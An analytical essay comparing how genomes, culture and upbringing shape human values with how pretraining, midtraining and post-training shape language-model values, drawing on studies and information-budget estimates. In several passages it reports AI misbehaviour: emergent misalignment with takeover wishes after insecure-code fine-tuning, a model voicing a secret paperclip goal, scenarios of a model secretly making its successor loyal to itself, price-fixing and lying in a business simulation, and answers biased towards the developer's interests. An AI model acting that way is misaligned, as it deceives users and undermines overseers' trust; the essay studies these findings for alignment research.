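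Reward also comes earlier in a human life than in a model's training. A child feels pain, comfort and disapproval while she is still working out what people are. Most language models learn to predict text first and get rewards only after they have a detailed model of the world. Karpathy gave Patel a practical reason for this order. At OpenAI he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, but the project came far too early. The agent pressed keys more or less at random and earned too little reward to learn anything. Developers now build such agents on pretrained language models, which already have the necessary representations.

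Rewarding values after pretraining has an advantage and a drawback. A developer who rewards honesty at that stage can rely on the model already having the concept, whereas a parent who praises a three-year-old for owning up has to hope that the child will form the right concept from the praise. But a pretrained model can also predict fairly well what raters like to hear, so the reward could teach it to please them instead of telling the truth. The three-year-old probably can't yet model her parents well enough for this to be a serious risk, and by the time she can, she may have had years of attachment to people who trust her. Reward after pretraining doesn't reproduce this sequence, though nobody has shown that the sequence is what makes children honest, and plenty of children lie.

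Natural selection gains information through deaths, whereas a learning brain can discard wrong hypotheses, which is much less wasteful. But Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, argues that learned behaviour still can't be more complex than the reward signals that select it. If so, a simple reward signal can't by itself specify a complicated set of values, and the complexity has to come from somewhere else, such as the prediction errors that build a model of the world.

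Karpathy doubts that reward plays a large part in human intelligence. He thinks people use reinforcement learning mostly for motor skills, like throwing a ball through a hoop, and not much for solving problems. He may be right about problem-solving, but that doesn't explain how people come to care about things.

People also go on learning, while most deployed models have fixed weights. Becoming a mother can change what a woman cares about within a year. If a user corrects a fixed-weight model on Monday, it starts Tuesday's conversation with the same weights. Fixed weights make a model easier to test, because customers get exactly the weights that the developer examined. But a badly learned value stays in place until the developer retrains the model.

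### A lifetime or a conversation?

If evolution corresponds to pretraining, the obvious candidate for lifetime learning is what a model learns within its context window, the text it can use at one time. Patel finds that models seem most intelligent there, for example when one detects its own mistake and backtracks. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* adds that a frontier model can often learn an unfamiliar notation from a single example. This resembles a child learning the word "zebra" from hearing it once at the zoo more closely than slow pretraining does.

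The way models store such information makes the match less convincing. Llama 3 keeps about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results for each token in its context, 35 million times the 0.07 bits its weights have available for each training token. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago and the context to working memory. A model can usually answer a question about a book roughly correctly from its weights, but it does much better with the relevant chapter in its context.

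Most of what a person learns over a lifetime is remembered only hazily. At 30,000 words a day, a context window of a million tokens would hold about a month of speech. The 200 million tokens of an upbringing would take up 64 terabytes at Llama's rate of memory use per token, several hundred times the size of the model. The context window therefore seems to correspond better to a morning's work than to a childhood, at least until developers find a way to move what a model learns there into its weights.

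The choice affects where one looks for a model's values. If lifetime experience corresponds to the context window, the model's values on release are like inborn temperament, and instructions from the company or the user are like upbringing. If it corresponds to training data, most of the upbringing is over before anyone uses the model.

### What the genome leaves to the surroundings

A genome can omit information that the environment reliably supplies. Kittens normally see edges at every angle, so their genes don't have to specify the final balance of cells that respond to each angle. In the 1930s, the zoologist Konrad Lorenz got newly hatched goslings to follow him as if he were their mother. The inherited rule seems to be something like "follow the first large moving thing you see", which is far shorter than a description of a goose and almost always leads goslings to follow one.

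Human infants depend on their surroundings in the same way. Any infant who survives has had somebody to feed and hold him, so genes for attachment only need to work when a caregiver is present. Nearly every child also grows up among people who talk, and children learn the language they hear, whether Danish or Swahili, though no genome contains either.

Development can go wrong when a child's surroundings don't provide the information it depends on. Many children who spent their first years in Romania's understaffed orphanages had lasting difficulty forming close attachments, although their genes were not unusual.

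So the genome's description depends on caregivers and speech as well as on an egg cell and a womb, which further limits what the small-genome argument can show. A developer who copied every human drive into code would still have to provide the rest, including people who react when the learner tells its first lie. Recorded text can only describe such reactions. But developers can also rely on a huge body of human writing that they needn't specify, and a pretrained model will have absorbed a good deal of it.

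### Culture as inheritance

Earlier generations built some of what surrounds a child. Krakauer calls this niche construction and suggests that it lets organisms become more complex by first making their environment more complex. Children inherit the information in a language, a legal code or a library without any change to their genes.

Pope has estimated how quickly this channel works. He assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, which comes to about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while selection makes one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the lasting culture,

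1.2 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁵,

so culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

The result depends mostly on two of these assumptions. The ten-thousandth is a guess, which Pope intends to be conservative. He also treats one update in one brain as worth at least as much as a generation of selection on a whole population. Counting bits gives a rough check. At 10 bits a second for 16 hours a day, a person takes in about 4.2 billion bits in 20 years, and a ten-thousandth of that is 420,000. This is 420,000 times the older limit of about 1 bit per generation for selection, but only 700 times the 600 bits in Hledík and colleagues' example. The calculation counts only one person, and millions of people learn at once, though much of what they learn is the same. Culture is very likely faster than selection, but how much faster is uncertain by a factor of hundreds.

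The speed of cultural change matters for values because a society's views on slavery or duelling can change in a few generations, before selection has had much effect. Pope describes culture as better training data that one generation prepares for the next. A text corpus can then be seen as inherited culture in a literal sense, and pretraining as a way to receive it all at once.

A child learns culture from particular people whose approval she wants, while a model learns it without any drives of its own. The child also learns mainly one family's and one town's version, whereas a corpus mixes sermons, court records and advice for swindlers. The corpus also omits some of what people teach. Most parents, for example, never record the look that stops a child from grabbing the last piece of cake.

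### Choosing the data

Developers can decide what goes into the training corpus. Evolution could influence what an ancestor saw or heard only indirectly, by shaping tastes and attention. Parents can choose what a child sees and hears, but only for one child at a time and with little control once the child can leave the house.

The simplest method is to filter the training data. A developer who decided separately whether to keep each of a million documents could supply up to a million bits of information. In practice, the developer writes a short rule, such as "leave out pages that teach people to defraud the elderly", and has a trained classifier apply it. The rule can be short because the classifier already has a concept of fraud.

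Developers can also pay people to create data that doesn't exist yet. Patel describes an industry with revenues of billions of dollars a year that hires lawyers to write realistic securities filings and office workers to turn old documents into polished Word files. These experts produce sample answers, explain their reasoning and write the rubrics others will use to grade a model. He estimates that every skill takes at least hundreds of experts. He also thinks of reinforcement learning as a way to make data, since the model produces many attempts, an automatic check picks out the good ones, and training makes similar answers more likely.

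Some useful training data has no human content. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* cites work by Lee and colleagues (2026), who first trained a network on 160 million tokens of shifting grid patterns, each generated by a hidden rule. The network then learned ordinary text up to 1.6 times as fast as one that started from scratch. The patterns also helped more than web text did, even when the web text had ten times as many tokens. Training on the patterns gave the network a disposition to look for rules, the sort of thing evolution would have had to build into the wiring.

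For values, the equivalent would be to write or select examples of the conduct a developer wants. An example conveys much more than a grade, since one page can show what an honest adviser said, what she lost by saying it and why she said it anyway. *Baby Scale* (2026), a study of models trained on the speech that individual children hear, likewise concludes that the composition and coverage of language data matter as well as the quantity. But a filter, like a grader, has access only to the text, so an essay in praise of honesty will pass whether its author was honest or was trying to sell something.

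## Does pretraining on human text supply values that evolution had to build in?

A large corpus contains many human judgements about who lied, who suffered for it and whether the liar had an excuse, and a network can't predict such text well without learning something about lies and harm. This supports a hopeful argument about AI, that post-training only has to select among values the model has already learned. Evolution had to produce human values through a genome that couldn't refer to any learned concept, whereas pretraining gives a model concepts of honesty and harm before anyone rewards it.

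In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, and got a capable assistant. They concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that a little further training can teach it how to style its answers. But good answers to ordinary questions don't show what a model will do when lying would earn more reward.

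### Representing, predicting and acting

Saying that a model "knows" a value can mean several things. A model represents honesty if its internal activity distinguishes honest people and statements from dishonest ones. It predicts honest people if it can believably continue a story about one. It acts honestly if its own answers are honest, even when lying would be advantageous. A model could do the first two without the third, just as a fraud investigator who recognizes honesty and can predict what honest and dishonest accountants will do may still cheat on his own taxes.

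Representations of character traits form very early in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looks for persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Adding such a vector to the activity makes the model's answers show more of the trait. In the open model OLMo-3, the vectors were present within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. Post-training changed how strongly the traits showed, but these vectors could still largely steer the model afterwards. The work covers only four traits, so it doesn't prove that every human value has such a direction.

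A pretrained model is also easily capable of prediction. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story completed by the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning the model after pretraining but before any post-training. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, without knowing that he wants it himself. David gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

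The training loss does not favour Linda over David, however. A network that could predict only honest people would do badly on a corpus with so many liars, so pretraining improves the portrayal of both honest people and liars. Whether a base model behaves honestly therefore depends on whose words it is continuing.

### Post-training as the choice of a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, think this explains a good deal about finished assistants. In their account, a network learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and earlier AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of these, which they call the Assistant. They credit the idea to several earlier writers.

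The account makes a prediction about training. If a developer trains a model to give answer y to prompt x, the model should become more like the sort of character who would give that answer. In its strictest form this is Bayes' rule,

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) · P(y | x, c),

where c is a possible character for the Assistant, P(c) is how likely the model took that character to be before training, and P(y | x, c) is how likely such a character would be to answer x with y.

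Suppose the initial odds are 1,000 to 1 that the Assistant is a conscientious programmer rather than a malicious one. Suppose that the malicious programmer would leave a certain kind of security hole half the time and the conscientious one 5 per cent of the time. Each insecure answer in the training data multiplies the odds of malice by ten. Three such answers make the two characters equally likely, and six make the malicious one 1,000 times as likely as the conscientious one. Actual fine-tuning takes many more examples, because gradient descent moves in small steps and doesn't perform this calculation. Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict form is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

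Still, it fits a result that surprised many people. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The models' output then included wishes to harm people or take over the world, even in conversations unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In a related case that Marks and colleagues describe, a model was trained to use archaic names for birds, and its output then gave the number of US states as 38, as it was in the late nineteenth century.

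Insecure code contains no information about whether to take over the world, so the connection must come from something the model had already learned about the kind of person who sabotages other people's programs. A second finding supports this reading, since the broad misalignment did not appear when researchers trained on the same insecure code but changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for it. In terms of the formula, a conscientious programmer would also write insecure code on request, so the code is no longer evidence of malice.

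Miles Wang and colleagues looked for the mechanism inside GPT-4o and found internal features that became more active in the misaligned versions. One, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, controlled the behaviour most strongly, and they could increase or reduce the misalignment by strengthening or weakening it. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

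Training text can shape the Assistant without showing it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models fine-tuned only on third-person stories about human characters, whose traits could then turn up in the Assistant. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) starts from the base model instead. If post-training mostly selects, the base model should already contain the ingredients of the finished character, and researchers should be able to learn about that character by questioning the base model.

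Such a broad effect from a small push is good evidence that the model already represented the values concerned. Unfortunately, these small pushes brought out characters nobody wanted. The corpus contains saboteurs and cartoon villains as well as honest advisers, and a small push can be enough to move the model from one to another. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". A machine that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal.

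### Changing how the corpus describes AI

If assistants draw on characters from the corpus, text about AI should matter more than its small share would suggest. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens, and changing only the material about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, a blocklist removed documents about AI, which cut about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

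The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' published goals or, secretly, to the model's own goals. About two thirds of the situations came from articles, and the synthetic documents covered similar ones. The rest came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for those.

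| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to situations that the documents didn't cover. The evidence that ordinary writing about AI does harm is less clear. A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the 45 per cent figure may partly reflect a small model choosing at random. Removing the text about AI reduced the figure, but adding documents about bad AI made no difference on the textbook questions.

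All four models then went through the same post-training, first on demonstrations and then on preference pairs. When the prompt described a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model pretrained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model pretrained on ordinary text. The model pretrained on extra documents about bad AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier to target in later training. If so, a developer who filters out every description of deception might leave the model without a concept that post-training needs.

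The good examples also worked when they were added at the very end of pretraining. About 500 million tokens of them led to a misalignment rate of 15.2 per cent after post-training, not much worse than the 13.2 per cent from roughly ten times as many tokens spread throughout pretraining.

These are small models answering two-option questions, and Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the runs with different random seeds. But the results complicate the hopeful argument. The model trained without text about AI had still been trained on a vast amount of human moral judgement, yet it chose the misaligned action in 22 to 31 per cent of cases. The largest improvement came from values that the researchers deliberately wrote into the corpus. So training text can instil values effectively, but the ordinary web did not supply these particular values in a form that the models applied to themselves.

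### Which stage sets the values a model expresses?

Post-training has several stages, and researchers have recently tried to find out which of them does the selecting. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tested Llama 3 and Qwen3 models throughout post-training with 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. They sampled five answers to each question and had GPT-4o classify each one as supportive, neutral or opposed.

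Most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate demonstrations, and much of it came early. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the neutral share of its answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points within the first 9 per cent of the training steps. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, barely changed in neutrality and became 15 points more supportive. Bhatia and colleagues think the neutrality came from GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers in WildChat and tended to avoid taking sides.

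The choice of demonstrations in each dataset taught a view on immigration, although neither dataset's makers set out to teach one. Selection happens whether or not a developer intends it.

Training on preferences usually changed these values much less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the data. In standard preference sets, the preferred and rejected answers tend to express nearly the same values, so the model can learn little from comparing them about which values to adopt. When they built synthetic pairs that differed in values, preference training could change the model's stance. The first stage's importance therefore seems to depend on the data developers usually use in each stage, rather than being a fixed property of the algorithms.

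Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the data more tightly. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They built 11 training sets, with one group's share of the answers ranging from 0 to 100 per cent, and trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion weights on them.

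Fine-tuning one base model produced versions that agreed with Democrats in anywhere from 0 to 99 per cent of the answers that matched either party. Pretraining had supplied both sets of opinions, and fine-tuning determined which the model expressed. The fine-tuned models also exaggerated the majority view in their fine-tuning data. On questions the data covered, a model trained on 70 per cent Democratic answers would side with Democrats more than 70 per cent of the time. The exaggeration was weaker when the models reasoned before answering.

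Such exaggeration could help with honesty if most demonstrations are frank and a few are flattering, but it would do harm if most were flattering. Liu and colleagues tested group opinions, though, so their findings may not apply to honesty in exactly the same way.

They also tried to undo the preferences they had created. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set brought every version back to neutral. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, left more of the old preference. A strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing examples before DPO made it neutral, and in some sequences that included reinforcement learning with GRPO, no mixture of examples restored neutrality.

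A preference was harder to change when it was present after both the first and the final training stage. Liu and colleagues applied several interventions that push a model towards the opposite answer. One of these, Override, flipped 58 per cent of answers in versions that were neutral after both stages, 10 per cent in versions that began neutral and ended up Republican, and 2 per cent in versions that were Republican throughout. Smaller models trained on a partisan model's outputs also acquired its leanings, even when the training data contained no explicit questions of opinion.

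### When later training conflicts with the prior

Developers want the values a model learns from documents to cover situations that post-training never demonstrates. Several groups have tried this with midtraining, which is further training on ordinary-looking documents between pretraining and post-training. In *Model spec midtraining*, the documents discuss the rules a model should follow and the reasons for them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then generalise to different values, depending on how the documents had explained the behaviour. Anthropic reports that training on 41 million tokens of such documents before fine-tuning reduced misaligned conduct more than fine-tuning alone, at every fine-tuning dataset size tested from 1,250 to 80,000 examples.

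Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, asked how well such an effect survives imperfect data. In their invented world, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that shares work fairly among qualified crews or by picking the cheapest crew. In the main experiment, they trained a model with about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens of text about clerks who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew.

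When following the charter later conflicted with choosing the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. A matching model midtrained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. The fine-tuning examples were consistent with both motives, so the difference came from the midtraining documents.

Then the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with cases that favoured profit over the charter. Charter-following fell from 90 to 13 per cent.

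Only 164 of the 8,192 examples carried information about which motive to adopt, so the result is less strange than the ratio of 190 million tokens to 164 examples suggests. "Choose the cheapest" fitted all 8,192 examples, whereas "follow the charter" failed on those 164. A learner that prefers whatever fits all its data would switch, and a prior of 9 to 1 would not prevent that for long. The documents could determine the motive only while later training provided no evidence about it.

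The model did not treat the 2 per cent of examples as mistakes. Human raters probably make mistakes more than 2 per cent of the time, and if those mistakes lean towards flattery, "please the rater" will fit the ratings better than "be honest". The reverse experiment had a slightly smaller effect. When 2 per cent of the examples favoured the charter, the profit-trained model's choice of the cheapest crew fell from 92 to 46 per cent.

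The change barely showed in conversation. The model that now followed the charter 13 per cent of the time recalled its clauses, and stated a preference for rules over profit, about as often as the model that followed it 90 per cent of the time. The first model could still represent the charter and describe a clerk who kept to it, but it no longer acted like that clerk.

Even after midtraining, models also often failed to follow rules that fine-tuning left out. In another test, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. Midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 per cent in a smaller one. The gain was smaller when the midtraining documents described those two clauses without worked examples.

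Baines and colleagues mostly trained one model per condition, in a deliberately simple setting, and they expect that AI companies have better methods. Their findings are compatible with Anthropic's because Anthropic's fine-tuning supported the values in the documents instead of contradicting them.

### Does a predictor share the motives it predicts?

Yudkowsky and Soares dispute an earlier step in the hopeful argument. They argue that a system can predict people without sharing their motives. A chess player may foresee that her opponent will attack because he is impatient, without becoming impatient herself. Pretraining selects a network for accurate prediction, and any goals it develops could be quite unlike those of the people it predicts.

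This is logically correct, so predicting text well doesn't by itself show that a model will behave well. It leaves open whether post-training tends to make a predicted character the source of the model's actions.

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on that question. At one end, the network is an alien creature, often drawn as a "shoggoth" from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. At the other end, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation. It has no goals of its own, and any goals in its output belong to the simulated character. In between, the network might have a simple mechanism for switching characters. If training rewarded it for keeping users engaged, it could keep switching characters until the user stayed, even if none of the characters wanted to hold anyone's attention.

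That middle case poses a problem for honesty, because each character could be sincere and users would still hear what they wanted to hear. For example, the mechanism might learn to select an optimist for a user who wants praise and a sceptic for one who wants criticism.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect that a model's behaviour comes mostly from characters it learned to simulate in pretraining. Post-training may teach a model little that is fundamentally new. And because a pretrained network can already simulate people who pursue goals, reusing that ability is a simple way to fit the training data. They compare this with evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different vertebrates instead of growing new limbs from nothing. The comparison makes reuse plausible, but programs have learned chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone, without human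 characters to imitate, so goal-directed behaviour can arise in other ways.

They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, and it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, much as a base model would. They take this as evidence against the strong shoggoth view, since no hidden goal appeared outside the conversation. The evidence is fairly weak, because a system with hidden goals would have no particular reason to reveal them there.

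Another test goes against the pure operating-system view. The researchers had a user announce a coin flip. Heads meant the model would get a dice problem, which it liked, and tails meant it would get a request for help with poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the user's sentence with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave both outcomes about even odds. A neutral simulator should not favour either outcome, so post-training had given the network something like a preference that also affected what it wrote for the user.

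A related objection is that text records what people say but not the drives behind it. In his conversation with Patel, Karpathy called models trained on such text "ghosts" rather than animals. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 explains why people crave sugar, it refers to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". It has learned from text how people who crave sugar talk, but it has no blood sugar and does not crave sugar itself.

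This hardly matters for many purposes, but innate drives also help keep human values stable, because they continue to correct what a person has learned. A model has no such independent source of correction unless training creates one. This is where pretraining falls furthest short of evolution. It supplies the concept of honesty, but at best an imitation of the reactions that make people care about honesty.

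### Does heavy reinforcement learning erase the prior?

Developers now do far more reinforcement learning than they did a few years ago, so a character that pretraining supplied has more opportunity to change. Marks and colleagues accept that large increases in post-training will probably make models less like their base models and leave more room for goals that belong to no character. They didn't notice their account becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, though they acknowledge that this is only an impression.

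Some experiments suggest that the prior fades. Baines and colleagues repeated their trading test on another model, replacing the fine-tuning examples with reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous cases. With supervised fine-tuning, midtraining on the charter had raised charter-following by 34 per cent over a control. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was 8 per cent, and every version ended up choosing profit slightly more often than not. When the model could reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word, used it to narrow down the candidates, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or ignored them.

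OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests the same hypothesis as Tice and colleagues, using the company's own training methods. According to Baines and colleagues' summary, the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during later training on reasoning, and midtraining brought no clear improvement in more realistic conversations and tasks. Tice and colleagues did not test this kind of reinforcement learning, so their 9 per cent figure may not hold after it.

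But Baines and colleagues also cite work at Anthropic by Jonathan Kutasov and others, in which training on documents about the company's constitution for Claude improved conduct in unfamiliar tasks, and the improvement could persist through later reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can also strengthen good conduct directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic situations and report improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training, that persisted under adversarial pressure. This is OpenAI's account of its own models, and the results depend on how well the benchmarks detect bad conduct.

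The amount of reinforcement learning probably matters less than what it rewards. Rewarding honest conduct can reinforce an honest character that the model acquired in pretraining. When training rewards only results, as in many programming tasks, that character can drift towards whatever gets results. Pretraining provides some protection against this drift at first, but perhaps not for long.

### The honest assistant

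In the earlier example of the user whose business plan has a flaw, a model can learn from its pretraining text what honesty is, how it differs from bluntness, how a kind adviser breaks bad news, and what tends to happen to people whose friends only praise them.

The corpus also contains flatterers, salesmen and advisers who are frank only when they have nothing to lose. In most conversations they all give the same answers as an honest adviser, so most training examples can't distinguish between them. A developer has to find the cases where they differ, and small details matter. Marks and colleagues discuss a model that has been told not to reveal its instructions. It could keep the secret by replying "I don't know" or "I can't say". "I don't know" is a lie, so they expect that training on it would make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things.

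Current assistants are still sometimes dishonest when another goal competes with honesty. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, tasked with running a business to maximise profit, fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. Qureshi's summary of an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans describes a subtler case. When users asked how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, Claude gave lower estimates if they said they might invest in Anthropic, but not if they mentioned Google or OpenAI. A single answer may not look like a lie, because the bias appears only when someone compares answers to different users.

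To make honesty stable, a developer would need demonstrations and rewards that favour honesty even when praise would please the user more, and later training that does not contradict them. The developer would also have to test the model in such situations after the final round of training. Asking the model whether it values honesty would not be enough, because the clerks in the trading experiment kept endorsing their charter after they had largely stopped following it.

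## Where does comparing information budgets break down?

In the trading experiment, 164 examples undid most of what the model had learned from 190 million tokens of documents. The size of an information channel is evidently a poor guide to its effect on values, but the too-few-bits and small-genome arguments both depend on channel size.

### The totals

The information used to train Olmo 3 is relatively easy to count because its developers, led by the Allen Institute for AI, published the data and settings for every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with 32 billion weights that reasons at length before it answers. This version learned from about 5.5 trillion tokens in its main pretraining stage, and later from 2.25 million demonstrations, 200,000 preference pairs and reinforcement learning.

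At no more than 1 bit each, the 200,000 preference labels carry at most 25 kilobytes. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model wrote eight answers to each of 128 prompts at every step, for 750 steps:

750 × 128 × 8 = 768,000 graded answers.

If every grade is a pass or a fail, the grades carry at most 768,000 bits, or 96 kilobytes. A fifth of the prompts were general chat, and another language model graded those answers out of ten, so each of those grades can carry up to 3.3 bits. Even if every answer received a ten-point grade, the total would be only about 320 kilobytes. The developers later extended the run to 2,300 steps, which roughly triples these figures.

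The weights are harder. At 16 bits each they take up 64 gigabytes, but training can't fill all of that space with information about the data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much it can fill. They trained small models on random strings, which contain nothing general to learn, so the models could only do better by memorising. The amount a model has stored is

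H(x) − H(x | θ),

where H(x) is the length of the strings x in bits, and H(x | θ) is the number of bits that somebody who had the trained weights θ would still need to write the strings down. As the researchers added strings, the stored amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. For Olmo 3 the calculation is

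32 × 10⁹ × 3.6 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹¹ bits ≈ 14 gigabytes.

This is a long extrapolation, since Morris and colleagues list capacities only for models with at most 6.9 million weights. Other measurements are lower. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), transformers, the type of network behind most language models, stored 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits using random labels, which would give Olmo 3 a capacity of 3 gigabytes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4 bits.

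These figures also measure memory for particulars, which may be the wrong measure for values. In one run in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, training cut the number of bits needed to encode random sequences the adapter had never seen from 1,068 to about 840. The adapter had learned something about random sequences in general, but its measured memory was zero because it had not learned any single sequence well enough to count. A general habit, such as frankness, might not register either.

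| Channel or store | Size | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Whole human genome | 775 megabytes | Capacity, at 2 bits per base |
| Part of the genome under selection | 64 megabytes | Upper bound for an estimated 250 million bases |
| Olmo 3's main pretraining text | 2 terabytes | Rough estimate of content, at an assumed 3 bits per token |
| Olmo 3's weights | 14 gigabytes | Capacity, extrapolated from small models |
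| Olmo 3's demonstrations (45 billion tokens) | 17 gigabytes | Rough estimate of content, at an assumed 3 bits per token |
| Olmo 3's preference labels | 25 kilobytes | Upper bound, at 1 bit per label |
| Olmo 3's graded answers | 96 kilobytes | Upper bound for pass-or-fail grades |

The 64-megabyte figure is an upper bound because selection often makes one letter only somewhat more likely than another, and such a slight preference carries less than 2 bits. Hledík and colleagues think the information in the whole genome is probably far below its capacity too. The assumed 3 bits per token include a lot of randomness.

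Correct arithmetic on this table can support opposite conclusions, depending on which rows are compared. Someone who thinks that training supplies too little information can point out that the 64 megabytes of genome are about 500 times the size of the 121 kilobytes of labels and grades. An optimist can compare that same part of the genome with the pretraining text, which is about 30,000 times larger.

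### Most of the bits concern something else

In their conversation about the brain, Patel asked Marblestone how many bases of DNA the brain's innate circuits take up. Marblestone didn't have an estimate. He said people have a lot in common genetically with yeast, because so much of the genome goes towards having a cell that can get energy, recycle waste and replicate. He suggested counting the genes that distinguish the cell types of the steering subsystem and determine how they connect, but even that count would include genes for breathing and balance circuits.

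The AI side of the table has the same problem. About 86,000 of Olmo 3's demonstrations, or 4 per cent, used prompts from safety datasets, as did 6 per cent of its preference pairs. The reinforcement learning stage had no safety category. About 80 per cent of its prompts tested mathematics, programming or exact compliance with instructions, so about 76 of the 96 kilobytes record results such as whether a sum was correct.

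These labels don't show what share of the information concerns values, though, and nobody has a good way to separate those bits from the rest. A safety example may teach the model only to refuse to write malware, while a worked solution in which the writer admits a mistake may teach it something about honesty.

If the selected part of the genome holds at most 64 megabytes, the part that builds human drives holds no more than that, and the small-genome argument needs only this upper bound. Comparisons between totals are less reliable. Byrnes's guess about the innate reward circuitry works out to roughly 200 kilobytes. If that is the relevant part of the genome, the pessimist's gap shrinks from 500-fold to less than twofold. This doesn't show that 121 kilobytes of grades are nearly enough, since most of them are about mathematics, but it removes the reason for thinking that they fall short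 by a factor of 500.

The optimist's comparison is no better. If one part in 100,000 of the pretraining text were about how an adviser should treat a client, that would still be 20 megabytes, but much of it might describe advisers who cheat.

Yudkowsky used the mutation rate to derive a limit of 25 megabytes on the meaningful information in the genome, but he withdrew the limit because his derivation contained an error. LessWrong's wiki page on the limit notes that the true figure could still be below 25 megabytes, which illustrates how little anyone knows about the genome's real content.

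### The cost depends on what the receiver has

Morris and colleagues give the example of a training document that contains a question asking for 2¹⁰⁰, followed by the 31-digit answer. A receiver who can't multiply needs about 3.3 bits for each digit, or 103 bits in all, while one who can multiply needs nothing beyond the question. The number of bits needed to convey the same answer therefore depends on what the receiver can already do.

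Concepts behave in the same way. Suppose a learner already has a million of them, and a developer wants to pick out one, such as honesty. That takes

log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits.

If the learner knows English but doesn't have the concept, the developer might explain it in a page of text. At about 1 bit per character, a 3,000-character page would take about 3,000 bits. For a learner without language, the developer would have to supply either the language as well or a great many examples, which could take millions of bits or more.

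This fault does the most damage to the simple form of the too-few-bits argument, which starts from the space of all possible goals and treats the learner as if it knew nothing. A pretrained model has used terabytes of text before anyone gives it a preference label. Suppose the intended values could be written as a list of 1,000 concepts the model already has, each with a 10-bit number for its importance. The list would need

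1,000 × (20 + 10) = 30,000 bits,

which is less than 4 kilobytes. Olmo 3's preference labels alone could carry more than six times that amount.

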